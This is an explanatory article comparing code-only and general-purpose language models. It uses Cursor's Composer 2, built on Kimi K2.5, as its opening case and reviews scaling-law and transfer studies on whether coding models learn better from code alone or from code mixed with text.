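# Code-only AI models and general-purpose models: ability, risk and evaluation

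## What is a code-only model?

A code-only model is a language model that its developers have narrowed to computer programming. General models, such as those behind well-known chatbots, learn from a broad mixture of text and are used for many kinds of work, including programming. People apply the label "code-only" loosely to a model trained only on program code, a general model given a lot of extra training in coding, and a system that blocks any output that isn't code. A model can be narrow in one of these ways but not the others, so the label alone is not enough to judge what the model can do or what harm it could cause.

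Composer 2 shows how the confusion arises. Cursor, an American company that makes a code editor with built-in AI, released the model on 19 March 2026. Its co-founder Aman Sanger told Bloomberg that the company had trained the model exclusively on code, which had allowed it to be smaller and cheaper. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) repeated his remarks, including "It won't be able to write poems." VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that within hours of the release, a developer posting as Fynn had routed Cursor's traffic through a proxy and found another model's identifier in the outgoing request. The identifier belonged to Kimi K2.5, a general model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which had released its weights for others to download and train further. Cursor had started from Kimi K2.5 but left that out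 of its announcement, an omission Sanger called "a miss".

Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, said that only about a quarter of the compute used for Composer 2 came from the base model, and the rest from Cursor's own training (The Indian Express, 2026). If so, Cursor used about three times as much compute on its own training as had gone into the base model. The Decoder instead reports the figure as a quarter of the "pretraining", which is a narrower quantity. The figure is Cursor's own, and what it implies depends on how such models are made.

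### How a language model is trained

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text such as a common word, part of a rare one, a bracket or a run of spaces. Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) count 100,000 characters of programmers' material as roughly 25,000 tokens in *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, so four characters per token is a fair rule of thumb. Their paper describes StarCoder2, a family of open coding models from BigCode, a research collaboration led by ServiceNow and Hugging Face.

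In pretraining, the model runs through a very large body of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Training aims to reduce the loss, which is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the true next token. With natural logarithms, a model that gives the right token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 on that token, and one that gives it nine tenths has a loss of 0.11. Developers also measure the loss on text they have kept out of training and call it validation loss. The same procedure teaches a model to close a bracket in code and to finish an English sentence, and the model uses the same parameters for both.

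Continued pretraining repeats this procedure on a chosen body of data, starting from an already trained model, called the base model. Developers do not erase the base model's earlier training first. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) says Cursor chose its base model by testing candidates on coding knowledge, on tracking a program's state, and on how well they predicted Cursor's own codebase. It chose Kimi K2.5, which has 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active at a time. Most of the compute for continued pretraining was used on sequences of 32,000 tokens. A shorter phase at 256,000 tokens followed, and then a brief round of supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from worked examples of coding tasks.

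In reinforcement learning (RL), by contrast, the model learns from its own attempts. Cursor's training system draws a coding problem, has the model attempt it several times, scores the results, and adjusts the parameters to make the better attempts more likely. The score can include more than correctness. Cognition, the company behind the coding product Devin, trained its coding model SWE-2 with a reward of the form *R* = *S* − *λC* (*Introducing SWE-2*, 2026). Here *S* is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed, *C* is the cost of the attempt, and *λ* sets how heavily cost counts at a given level of effort. A correct solution therefore earns a smaller reward if it took more work to reach.

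Composer 2 and SWE-2 are meant to run as coding agents, which read files, run commands, check the results and edit code over many steps. The model itself only produces tokens. The software around it, called the harness, carries out the commands, returns the results and supplies the prompt and any memory between steps. Composer 2's harness lets it read and edit files, run shell commands, search a codebase and search the web, and Cursor trained the model in the same harness that customers use. A model and its harness can still be separated. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reported that SpaceX, which bought Cursor in August 2026, kept the harness when it renamed the product Grok Build on 30 November, while the accompanying terminal tool gained support for models from Anthropic and Google.

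Robinson's quarter is a share of compute, which doesn't measure how much of the model's knowledge came from each stage of training. Cursor started with Kimi K2.5's parameters, which already held whatever that model had learnt from general text. Heavy training on code may have erased some of that knowledge, but only a test could show how much.

The claim doesn't quite hold even if Sanger meant only the training Cursor did itself. Cursor's researchers call their data mix "code-dominated", and Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, the company's short summary, says the mix "emphasizes code". Neither phrase means code alone. The remark about size doesn't hold either, since Composer 2's trillion parameters come from Kimi K2.5, and it did not get small by leaving text out.

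### Data, specialisation and output

A code-trained model is trained only on program code and the material stored with it. A coding specialist is a general model trained further, mainly on coding data and coding tasks. Code-restricted output is a setup, usable with any kind of model, that lets through only text that parses as code in a given language.

Composer 2 is a coding specialist. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano of Cursor compared a model to a storage drive with a limited number of bits and suggested giving all of them to a single task. The task he had in mind was software engineering inside Cursor, which is narrower than programming in general. This describes the model's purpose, but doesn't specify what it was trained on or limit what it may write. Composer 2 answers questions and writes plans as well as changing files, so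 a good part of its output is ordinary prose.

The standard example of restricted output is a text-to-SQL system, which takes a question in English and returns a query in SQL, the usual language for databases. A developer can enforce this with constrained decoding, which at each step blocks every token that could not continue a valid query. A prover that accepts only Lean, a language for computer-checkable mathematical proofs, is restricted in much the same way. In both cases, the underlying model may be fully general-purpose.

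| System | Training data | Specialised in coding? | Output limited to code? |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-15B | Mostly source code, with some encyclopaedia, science and maths text | Yes, from the start | No |
| JetBrains Mellum | "Primarily" code | Yes, from the start | No |
| Composer 2 | Kimi K2.5's general data, then mostly code | Yes, by continued pretraining and RL | No |
| SWE-2 | Kimi K3's general data, then coding tasks | Yes, by RL | No |
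| Text-to-SQL system with a filter | Any | Not necessarily | Yes, SQL only |

None of the four named models was trained only on code. StarCoder2-15B, the largest of its family, was trained on 913 billion distinct tokens, of which about 775 billion (85%) came from source repositories. Another 6 billion came from Wikipedia, 30 billion from scientific papers and 14 billion from mathematical web pages. Text from these three sources need not be about software, and it makes up roughly one token in eighteen.

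The smallest version, StarCoder2-3B, comes closer because its developers left those three sources out. They thought a small model has limited capacity and should see less varied data; they weren't aiming for safety or purity. They still kept Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, and a few small collections that include school math word problems.

Mellum, from the Czech toolmaker JetBrains, is a similar case. JetBrains stresses in *Mellum Goes Open Source* (2025) that it trained the model from scratch. Mellum completes code as a programmer types, and JetBrains kept it to 4 billion parameters so that suggestions would come quickly and cheaply. JetBrains says it trained the model on over 4 trillion tokens. In *Mellum* (2025), it describes the model as "trained primarily on code", so the training data may have included other text.

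SWE-2 shows how blurred the line between specialist and general models has become. Cognition built it on Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* presents as a model for coding, knowledge work and reasoning that can also process images. But Kimi K3 had already been through extensive reinforcement learning for agentic coding, so much of the specialisation had taken place in the general model before Cognition started work on it.

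The meaning of Sanger's line about poems depends on which of the three names applies. It would be a guess about what the model never had the chance to learn if the model were code-trained. For a specialist, it would be a claim that a skill has faded, which anyone with access could test by asking for a poem. For a model with restricted output, it would describe a rule that the surrounding software enforces, whatever the model has learnt. Sanger was describing a specialist, but he gave the kind of reason that fits a code-trained model.

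### From Codex to the specialists of 2026

The first widely known coding model, Codex, was already a specialist. OpenAI made it in 2021 by training a GPT language model further on public code from GitHub, the main site where programmers store and share their work. Meta built Code Llama the same way in 2023, starting from its general model Llama 2. BigCode instead trained its models from scratch, releasing SantaCoder in December 2022, with 1.1 billion parameters and three programming languages, StarCoder in May 2023, and StarCoder2 in early 2024. Mellum continued that approach in 2025 with a model for code completion. The specialists of 2026 returned to general bases, which were now very large. Cursor built Composer 2.5, released in May, on the same Kimi K2.5 checkpoint as its predecessor. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* notes that Cursor did not disclose its additional training data,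 so outsiders cannot check how much of it was code. SWE-2 followed in September. By then some of the specialists' makers were broadening their models again. Engadget's *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* describes Grok 4.5, the first model Cursor built with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, as designed for knowledge work as well as coding. In November Cognition released SWE-2.1, trained on tasks that ranged from science to cybersecurity, and in *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) it attributed much of the gain in coding to "targeting general intelligence". This is Cognition's account of its own product, though an unexpected one from a company that sells specialist models.

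### What code data contains

A model trained only on code would still learn from a great deal of English, because code datasets can include prose. The Stack v2, the dataset used to train StarCoder2, contains about 3.28 billion source files from 104 million GitHub repositories, according to BigCode's *The Stack v2*. The files come from Software Heritage, a non-profit archive of public software. The dataset's 658 "languages" include some that aren't programming languages, such as Markdown, a simple way of formatting prose that programmers use for manuals and for the "readme" file that introduces a project.

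Markdown is the largest language in the training data for StarCoder2-15B. It takes up 244 gigabytes, compared with 211 for C++ and 192 for Python, and makes up about an eighth of the total for the 32 popular languages that Lozhkov and colleagues tabulate. This is partly because they chose to cut Java and JavaScript to about 200 gigabytes each and HTML to 100, but not Markdown, which they expected to contain documentation.

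Program files also contain prose in the form of comments, which the computer ignores. Programmers write them to explain what code is for or to warn others not to change it. Most of the natural language in GitHub code is English, and BigCode cautions that comments may contain harmful or offensive language that a model could learn.

The training data also includes discussions about code. GitHub issues, where users report faults and developers reply, supplied 11 billion tokens. Lozhkov and colleagues removed automated comments, replaced usernames with numbers, and treated the presence of two or more people as a sign of quality, so their filters favoured conversation. Pull requests, which are proposals to change a project, supplied another 20 billion tokens. Each has a title, a description and the changed lines, and often a discussion in which reviewers object and the author revises the proposal.

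Notebooks mix prose and code most closely. They are documents that alternate paragraphs of explanation with runnable code and its results. The StarCoder2 developers kept that order in one version of the data, because the paragraph before a block of code works as a natural instruction for writing it. They also collected package manuals, tutorials and the text of 3,541 free programming books in English, Chinese, Japanese, Spanish and other languages, though all the documentation totaled under 2 billion tokens.

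Dataset builders differ on how much of this counts as "code". The Stack v3, Hugging Face's much larger successor, has about 4.9 trillion tokens from 173 million repositories in its training release. According to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, it contains only source code and notebooks, with no issues, pull requests or separate documentation. A model trained only on The Stack v3 would fit the strict definition of code-trained, though its training data would still include the comments in those source files and the explanations in the notebooks.

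## Does a coding model learn better from code alone or from code and text?

A training run covers a fixed number of tokens, so every token of Wikipedia takes the place of a token of code. Developers who include text expect the model to learn something from it that helps with programming. Researchers can test this by training otherwise identical models on different data and comparing their validation loss on code. In these experiments, adding text tends to lower the loss when code is scarce and raise it when code is plentiful. But most of the experiments measure only how well a model predicts code, which can improve without the model getting better at understanding what a programmer wants.

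### Text in the training mix

Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison in *Scaling Laws for Code*. They trained 117 models on each of three datasets: code alone, 70% code and 30% ordinary text, and 30% code and 70% text. The models had 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters and were trained on 2 to 128 billion tokens. The training code came from public GitHub repositories. The researchers validated the models on 6.3 million tokens of production code from a private codebase, which the models are unlikely to have seen.

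They then fitted a scaling law to the results, a formula that predicts the loss *L* from the number of parameters *N* and the number of training tokens *D*. The simpler of the two formulas they tried gave, for pure code:

*L* = 0.2193 + 534.374 / *N*^0.4853 + 76.0743 / *D*^0.2983

The second term shrinks as the model grows, and the third as the data grows. The constant is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both. Luo and colleagues preferred a more complicated formula, the Farseer law, in which larger models also learn faster from each token. It fitted their results with an average error of 0.82%, compared with 1.03% for the simpler formula.

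Training compute rises with both *N* and *D*, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute can increase one only by reducing the other. For ordinary text, an established rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter. For code, the best ratio under the Farseer law was about 150 for a training run of 5.36 × 10^21 arithmetic operations. Luo and colleagues checked this by training three more models on pure code with the same amount of compute.

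| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.37 billion | 127 billion | 20 | 0.2568 |
| 2.27 billion | 341 billion | 150 | 0.2538 |
| 1.34 billion | 567 billion | 424 | 0.2585 |

The 2.27-billion-parameter model had the lowest loss, although it was about a third the size of the largest. Luo and colleagues attribute this to repetition in code. A model soon learns the common patterns, and then needs a great many files to learn anything new. The best ratio also rises with the budget, so anyone training a large code model is likely to run short of good code, which makes text look attractive as a supplement.

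Text became less useful as a supplement to code as models grew. At 31.6 million parameters, both mixes gave a lower loss than pure code below about 40 code tokens per parameter, and the 70/30 mix stayed ahead until the ratio approached 300. The text-heavy mix was the best only below a ratio of 5, which is too low to be practical. At 173 million parameters, the advantage of mixing had almost disappeared. At 0.94 billion, pure code gave a lower loss than either mix at every ratio.

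These ratios count only code tokens. At 7 billion code tokens, a 70/30 model has also trained on 3 billion tokens of text, and a 30/70 model on about 16 billion. The text is therefore added to the code rather than replacing any of it, and training on it required extra compute. That makes the result at 0.94 billion parameters more striking, because models trained on the same amount of code plus additional text were worse at predicting code. For the smallest models, some of the advantage from adding text may simply come from more training.

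The small-model result has a bigger problem because Luo and colleagues trained no models below 0.2 billion parameters. Their curves for 31.6 million and 173 million parameters extend the fitted law beyond the data, although the paper describes the smaller one as empirical validation. The result in favour of pure code at larger sizes deserves more confidence because it lies within the range of models they trained. But it doesn't rule out a benefit from a small share of text, since they tested no mixes between 70% and 100% code, the range that includes StarCoder2-15B's mix.

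Luo and colleagues suggest that text stops a small model from fitting too closely to a small sample of code and gives it some general knowledge. A larger model with more code can learn what it needs from the code, and the text then shifts its parameters towards a different kind of data.

### Text first, then code

Most coding models learn from text indirectly, by starting from a base model already trained on it. In 2021, OpenAI tried training Codex both from GPT-3 and from scratch. Starting from GPT-3 didn't improve the final result, possibly because the code dataset was so large, but the model learned faster, so OpenAI kept that approach. Meta saw a clearer gain with Code Llama in 2023. It trained a 7-billion-parameter model with the same architecture from scratch on the same data, and that model's final loss only matched Code Llama's at about the halfway point of training. The comparison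 doesn't count the compute used to train Llama 2, Code Llama's base model.

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, worked out how much code a head start of this kind is worth. They trained some models on Python from scratch and others on English text first and Python afterwards. Then they calculated how much extra Python a from-scratch model of the same size would need to match the loss of the text-trained one. They called this amount the effective data transferred, *D_T*. When Python was scarce, it followed a simple formula:

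*D_T* = *k* · *D_F*^*α* · *N*^*β*

Here *D_F* is the number of characters of Python in the second stage of training, and *N* is the number of parameters, not counting those for the vocabulary and token positions. For models trained on text and then Python, the researchers found *k* = 19,000, *α* = 0.18 and *β* = 0.38.

For a model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, *N*^0.38 is about 774 and *D_F*^0.18 is about 9.7, so *D_T* is 19,000 × 9.7 × 774, or roughly 142 million characters. Training on text first therefore helps the model as much as adding about 475 times the Python it was given. Hernandez and colleagues read a multiple of about 1,000 from their measured curves at the same point, so the formula is only a rough guide here. If the formula still holds with a hundred times as much Python, *D_T* rises to only 326 million characters and the multiple drops to 11.

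Because *β* is about twice *α*, making the model ten times larger raises *D_T* about as much as giving it a hundred times more Python.

Hernandez and colleagues concluded that most of the transfer came from English rather than from any Python already in the English text. The effect in the larger models was about what they would have got if Python had made up 0.3% of the text, so they added that much. If hidden Python had been the whole explanation, this should have doubled the effective data, but the effective data increased 4.5-fold.

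They also tried a first stage that was half text and half code in languages other than Python. This raised *k* to 210,000 and lowered *α* to 0.096, while *β* stayed the same. They then extended both formulas to a model the size of GPT-3 with no Python training, and estimated that training on text alone was equivalent to training on 370 million characters of Python, and the half-code mix to 4.1 billion. They had expected the other languages to make more difference, and they call the calculation speculative because it goes far beyond the models they trained. 370 million characters is about 93 million tokens, a tiny amount compared with the hundreds of billions that StarCoder2-15B trained on.

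Training on text first can even hold a model back. Hernandez and colleagues found that one-million-parameter models given more than 100 million characters of Python did better when trained from scratch than when trained on text first. The small text-trained models never caught up, even with 10 or 100 times the data that a model of that size needs to come within 1% of its best possible loss. The researchers called this effect ossification. A text-trained model starts with its parameters set for predicting English, and training on code has to undo some of that. Those settings are a better start than random ones when code is scarce, but they become an obstacle when there is enough code for a model trained from scratch to find good settings of its own. The researchers hadn't tuned the training procedure for the second stage, when the models learned code, so better tuning might have removed the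 problem. They also caution that large models might behave differently.

In Hernandez and colleagues' formula, larger models gain more from text, whereas Luo and colleagues found that they gain less. Much of this apparent disagreement comes from how much code each model received. Hernandez and colleagues held the amount of Python fixed as the models grew, so the largest ones had far too little for their size. Luo and colleagues compared models at the same number of code tokens per parameter, so their larger models also got more code. At 18 tokens per parameter, a model with 0.94 billion parameters gets 17 billion tokens of code, about three times the whole Python dataset in the earlier study.

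The conflicting results for very small models are harder to reconcile. Hernandez and colleagues' one-million-parameter models already did better without text at about 25 tokens per parameter, but according to Luo and colleagues' curves, text helps a 31.6-million-parameter model up to a ratio of nearly 300. Hernandez and colleagues' result carries more weight because it comes from models they actually trained. However, those models finished training on text before starting on code, so the result may not fully apply to models trained on a mix of the two throughout.

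Hernandez and colleagues didn't vary the amount of text in the first stage. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) includes it in a later formula:

*L* = (*A* · *p*^−*α* + *G*) · *f*^−*β* + *E*

In this formula, *p* is the amount of pretraining data, *f* is the amount of fine-tuning data, *E* is the loss that no amount of either can remove, and the exponents are new constants. As *p* grows, the term with *A* shrinks towards zero, but *G*, which the paper calls the transfer gap, remains. If the gap between text and code is wide, a longer first stage on text soon stops helping, and only more code will lower the loss.

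### Which text, and which code?

The experiments so far treat all text alike, but a novel and a physics paper may not be equally useful for learning to code. In *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026) separated training data into eight kinds: books, code, encyclopedias, legal text, mathematics, questions and answers, science, and general web pages. They collected 52 open models, from 70 million to 20 billion parameters, whose developers had documented the training mix. For each kind of data, they estimated whether a larger share made a model improve faster or slower on a given test as its training data grew.

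On HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems, code in the training data sped up improvement, with coefficients of +0.47 and +0.59. Mathematics had larger coefficients, +1.34 and +1.44, while books and encyclopedias slowed improvement. Removing code from the open dataset Dolma 1.7 cut the exponent that governs learning on HumanEval from 0.45 to 0.18. At an exponent of 0.45, ten times more data removes about 65% of the loss that training can still reduce, compared with about 34% at 0.18.

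The 52 models differ in many ways besides their data, and their data mixes vary in only a few ways. This makes it hard to separate the effect of one ingredient from another, so it would be rash to conclude that mathematics is better than code for learning to code. Hamidieh and colleagues therefore trained new models on the mixes that their formula predicted would be best and worst. For HumanEval, the predicted best mix gave most weight to mathematics and code, and the predicted worst to books and encyclopedias. At 150 million parameters, training on the predicted best mix gave a loss 16.9% lower than training on an equal blend of all the domains, and training on the predicted worst mix gave a loss 21.9% higher.

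None of these models was trained on code alone, so the study can't show whether code with mathematics works better. It does offer a possible reason for Luo and colleagues' result. Their ordinary text may have contained a lot of material like books and encyclopedias, the kind most likely to interfere.

The mix of programming languages also matters. In a separate study with the same main title, *Scaling Laws for Code*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared training twice on 64 billion tokens of one programming language with training once on those tokens and once on 64 billion tokens of another language. Six of the seven languages they tested did better with a partner. Java gained the most, with a loss about 20% lower when paired with C#, which has a similar structure. Python did slightly worse with five of its six partners. The paper's table and text give different figures for several pairs,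 so the directions of the effects are more reliable than their exact sizes. Repeated data is also an easy baseline to beat. Even so, a developer who is short of Java data has good reason to try adding C# before ordinary text.

Companies that build coding models have often trained them on some text as well as code. Alibaba's Qwen team tried three mixes for Qwen2.5-Coder in 2024: pure code; 85% code, 10% text and 5% mathematics; and 70% code, 20% text and 10% mathematics. It chose the last. But the team judged the mixes on mathematics and general knowledge as well as coding, which put pure code at a disadvantage. The trial therefore doesn't settle which mix is best for coding alone.

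Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (2026) describes a choice of training data that depended more directly on code. SWE-2 Flash is a smaller relative of SWE-2, built on Inkling-Small, an open model from the American company Thinking Machines. Before reinforcement learning, Cognition continued the model's pretraining, a stage the company calls mid-training. To choose the data for this stage, it assembled a held-out set of high-quality code and trained on a baseline mix. It then measured how many tokens each alternative mix needed to reach the same validation loss, with fewer tokens meaning a more efficient mix.

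Cognition used loss on code to guide its choice of training data and still included text, choosing a few trillion tokens of "high-quality scientific articles, blogs, code, and other sources". This is hard to reconcile with Luo and colleagues' finding, although the circumstances differ. Cognition started from a trained general model, selected its text for quality, and may not have had trillions of tokens of equally good code. In its post, Cognition doesn't give the proportions or say whether any of the candidate mixes was pure code, so outsiders can't tell how much the articles and blogs contributed.

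### What a lower loss leaves out

Choosing data by validation loss only makes sense if a lower loss leads to better programming later. In the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, Cursor's researchers tested this link on Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, an open coding model smaller than Composer 2. They gave versions of the model small, medium and large amounts of continued pretraining, then put each through the same brief supervised fine-tuning and the same reinforcement learning (RL). The versions with lower loss before RL earned higher rewards after the same number of RL steps.

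This is useful evidence that loss matters, but it comes from three versions of one model. All three used the same recipe, so they differed in the amount of code-heavy data they had seen, not the kind. The experiment doesn't show that a developer who lowers the loss by removing text from the training data would see the same benefit after RL.

Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 over DeepSeek V3.2 as the base model for Composer 2. DeepSeek V3.2 predicted Cursor's private codebase better, with a total loss about 15% lower, and was better at keeping track of edits to a file. But Kimi K2.5 scored 83.2% on a test of coding knowledge, against 68.9% for DeepSeek V3.2, and it ran efficiently on Cursor's systems.

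Validation loss is an average over tokens, so it can't show whether a model has become better at choosing an approach or only at predicting routine details. Suppose a function has 500 tokens and one of them decides which approach the program takes. If a model raises its probability for that token from 0.1 to 0.9, its average loss falls by about 0.0044. The loss would fall by the same amount if the model raised its probabilities very slightly for every bracket and variable name. Validation loss also counts the original programmer's choice as the only right answer, so a model that would have chosen a different but equally good design gets a worse score.

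Held-out code also omits most of the work that comes before it. One task in Cursor's internal test set begins with a short complaint that a scoring job reported failure after three attempts, even though the second and third had succeeded. The cause was a faulty build tool, which had translated the source code in a way that carried an old error into later attempts. The logs also contained unrelated, misleading warnings. To fix the problem, an agent has to work out what the user means, decide where to look and give up on false leads, none of which appears in the finished file.

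Requests like this one are typical of Cursor's set, where the median description is 390 characters long, compared with 1,185 or more in the public benchmarks Cursor examined. Since people write such requests in ordinary language, training on text might well help a model interpret them. Luo and colleagues only measured how well the models continued existing code, so their experiment can't detect this benefit. A pure-code model could score higher in their experiment and still be the worse choice for a coding agent.

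### Does code improve other kinds of reasoning?

Developers of general models ask the opposite question, whether adding code to the training data helps with tasks unrelated to programming. *To Code, or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi et al., 2024) found that it does. Models with code in their training data scored up to 8.2% higher, in relative terms, than text-only models on natural-language reasoning, and somewhat higher on world knowledge.

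Petty and colleagues got a more mixed result the same year in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* More code in pretraining improved performance on mathematics and on tasks with a structured answer, such as turning a sentence into a logical formula. It could also harm performance on tasks that depend on grammar or on knowledge of the real world.

The stage of training at which a model sees code may also matter. Hamidieh and colleagues cite 2023 work by Ma and colleagues in which code improved general reasoning when it was part of pretraining and not just of later fine-tuning. They also cite a 2024 study by Kim and colleagues, who found that code pretraining made models better at entity tracking. This means keeping track of what has happened to the things a text mentions, much as a programmer follows the value of a variable.

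Hamidieh and colleagues' analysis suggests that code is most useful when combined with other kinds of data. Across their 52 models, code with scientific text and code with mathematics had the largest joint effects of any pairs, beyond what each kind of data contributed separately. They estimated these effects over eleven tests together, two of them coding tests, so the figures don't isolate the effect on reasoning. Their training experiments didn't test the pairs, because they chose the mixes based on the separate effect of each kind of data.

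The benefit also depends on keeping text in the training data. When Aryabumi and colleagues trained a model only on code, it did worse than a text-only model at natural-language reasoning and much worse on world knowledge.

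## Why can a narrow skill need broad training?

The simplest argument for a narrow model is that a model can hold only so much, so whatever it learns about Roman history takes up room it could have used for programming. Federico Cassano made this argument by comparing a model to a storage drive. Sonya Huang of Sequoia Capital asked him whether it went against the "bitter lesson", AI researchers' name for the observation that general methods with more computing power tend to beat specialised ones. Cassano replied that Cursor was scaling up too, but with data for one task, and that it had to free the weights from "distractions" to take in more of that data.

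If he is right, a narrow model could be smaller for the same coding ability, or better at coding for the same size. Either gain depends on storage being the main limit on coding models.

### How much can a model store?

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much factual knowledge a language model can hold. They invented biographies of up to 20 million people, with details such as birth dates, universities and employers, and trained models on them from scratch. Because they drew the details at random, they could calculate how many bits it takes to record them, then estimate from a model's accuracy how many it had stored. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, and about 1 bit per parameter after seeing it 100 times.

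Kimi K2.5, the base model for Composer 2, has 1.04 trillion parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, it would hold 2.08 trillion bits, or 260 gigabytes. Kimi K2.5 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means its layers contain many subnetworks, called experts, and only a few of them process each token. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models of this kind stored about 1.3 times less, which would reduce the total to 200 gigabytes.

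The figure also depends on what the model has to memorise. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) reports about 3.6 bits per parameter with random data, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 with random labels. At those rates, Kimi K2.5 could memorise roughly 470 and 100 gigabytes respectively.

General knowledge may take up little of this space. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which is under 1% of 2.08 trillion. Obscure facts could take up far more space. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model would need about a trillion parameters to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a large public database, in 100 passes through the data. So general facts could fill a model as large as Kimi K2.5,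 but only if its developers trained it on even the obscure ones many times.

Coding also seems to depend less on storage than factual knowledge does. In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) trained models of 40 million to 8 billion parameters at nine compute budgets. For each budget, they looked for the model size with the lowest loss on the correct answers to coding tests, and did the same for factual questions. The best models for coding were smaller and trained on more data than the best models for factual questions. This agrees with the high ratio of tokens to parameters that Luo and colleagues reported for code.

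Roberts and colleagues also found some support for Cassano. When they raised the share of code in the training data from about 11% to over 80%, the best model size for coding rose, so a specialist does benefit more from extra capacity than a general model does. Answering factual questions still required more parameters than coding did at the same share of relevant data. But the researchers tried these mixes only at their smallest compute budget, and even their largest models had less than a hundredth of Kimi K2.5's parameters.

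Irrelevant data can also do harm by making useful facts harder to learn. Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on seven tokens of junk for every useful token. When each useful fact appeared 100 times, the models stored 20 times less useful knowledge than models that had seen the facts equally often without the junk. Even with 1,000 appearances, they stored 1.3 times less than the junk-free models had after 100. Putting a special token in front of the useful text also helped, cutting the reduction in stored knowledge at 100 appearances from 20 times to 2 times. A developer worried about distractions can therefore undo much of the damage by repeating or labelling the important material, without removing the rest. Cassano says Cursor's own continued pretraining still included web data and "world knowledge".

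### Skills that build on other skills

The storage argument treats skills as separate items, so leaving one out makes room for another. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024), in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws*, worked out how learning would go if skills really were separate. Their skills are parity tasks. The parity of a group of bits is 1 if the group contains an odd number of ones, and 0 if it contains an even number. Each skill uses a different group of bits in a string, and the network has to discover which ones. In a simplified model, the strength *R* of a skill after training for a time *T* is:

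*R*(*T*) = *S* / (1 + (*S*/*R*(0) − 1) · *e*^(−2*ηpST*))

Here *S* is the strength of a fully learned skill, *R*(0) is the strength at the start, *η* is the learning rate, and *p* is the share of training examples that use the skill. Since *p* and *T* appear only as a product, raising *p* from one fifth to one cuts the training time *T* to a fifth. If skills are independent, narrow training is faster.

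In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) changed the task so that one skill builds on others. A small example uses three skills and the 12-bit string 1 0 1 1 0 0 1 0 1 0 0 1.

| Skill | Positions it uses | Bits there | Number of ones | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 9 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2, 7, 12 | 0, 1, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| C | All six | 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 | 5 | 1 |

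Extra "control bits" indicate which skill an example calls for, but not which positions matter. A network trained only on C has to find the right six positions out of 924 possible sets of six. Finding five of them doesn't help, because the missing bit is as likely to be 1 as 0, so the network's answers are still right only half the time. Finding only some of the positions doesn't help with skill A either, but there are only 220 possible sets of three. Once the network has learned A and B, it can get C from their answers, because C is 1 exactly when A and B differ.

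Michaud and colleagues used four simple skills, each the parity of 4 bits out of 64, and a composite skill that was the parity of all 16 of those bits. There are 635,376 ways to choose 4 bits out of 64, and about 490 trillion ways to choose 16. These numbers give an idea of how much harder the composite is to find directly, although networks don't try the sets one by one.

The researchers trained 40 networks on equal numbers of examples of all five skills. Of these, 27 learned the composite skill within 2 billion examples, typically in under 200 million. They then trained 40 networks on the composite skill alone, and none learned it within 2 billion examples. Only a fifth of the examples in the broad mix were composite, so the successful networks typically needed no more than 40 million of those, while the narrow networks failed after seeing 50 times as many.

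Michaud and colleagues suggest that a network computes the simple parities in its first layer and combines them in the next. Networks with two hidden layers did learn faster than networks with one, and more of them succeeded (27 against 19). Enlarging the one-layer networks to match the size of the two-layer ones didn't help, as only 16 succeeded. But even the one-layer networks did better when trained on the broad mix than on the composite alone, so combining results from an earlier layer can't be the whole explanation.

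*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) extends the parity task and derives an approximate rule for how long a skill takes to learn, covering both independent and dependent skills. The time is proportional to *κ*/*p*, where *p* is again the share of examples that use the skill, and *κ* is how hard the skill is to learn given what the network has already learned. Narrow training raises *p*. Broad training lowers *p*, but it can also lower *κ* by teaching the skills that the hard one depends on. In Michaud and colleagues' experiment, adding the simple skills cut *p* to a fifth, but the drop in *κ* more than offset this. With independent skills, *κ* stays the same, so broad training only slows learning.

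But a network may not build on simple skills even when they are in the data. Minniti and colleagues trained networks on simple tasks and on more complex tasks built from them, and varied how often each kind appeared. When the complex tasks were 1.1 times as common as the simple ones, the networks learned the simple ones first. When they were five times as common, the networks learned most of the complex tasks first, apparently by finding direct shortcuts.

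### From parity to programming

Michaud and colleagues call their parity task "fairly contrived" and point out that self-driving cars don't need to learn from a broad collection of text. Parity is an extreme case because a partly correct solution doesn't improve the model's predictions. In code, by contrast, a model that has partly learned how loops work can already predict many of the tokens in a loop, so training can improve it gradually.

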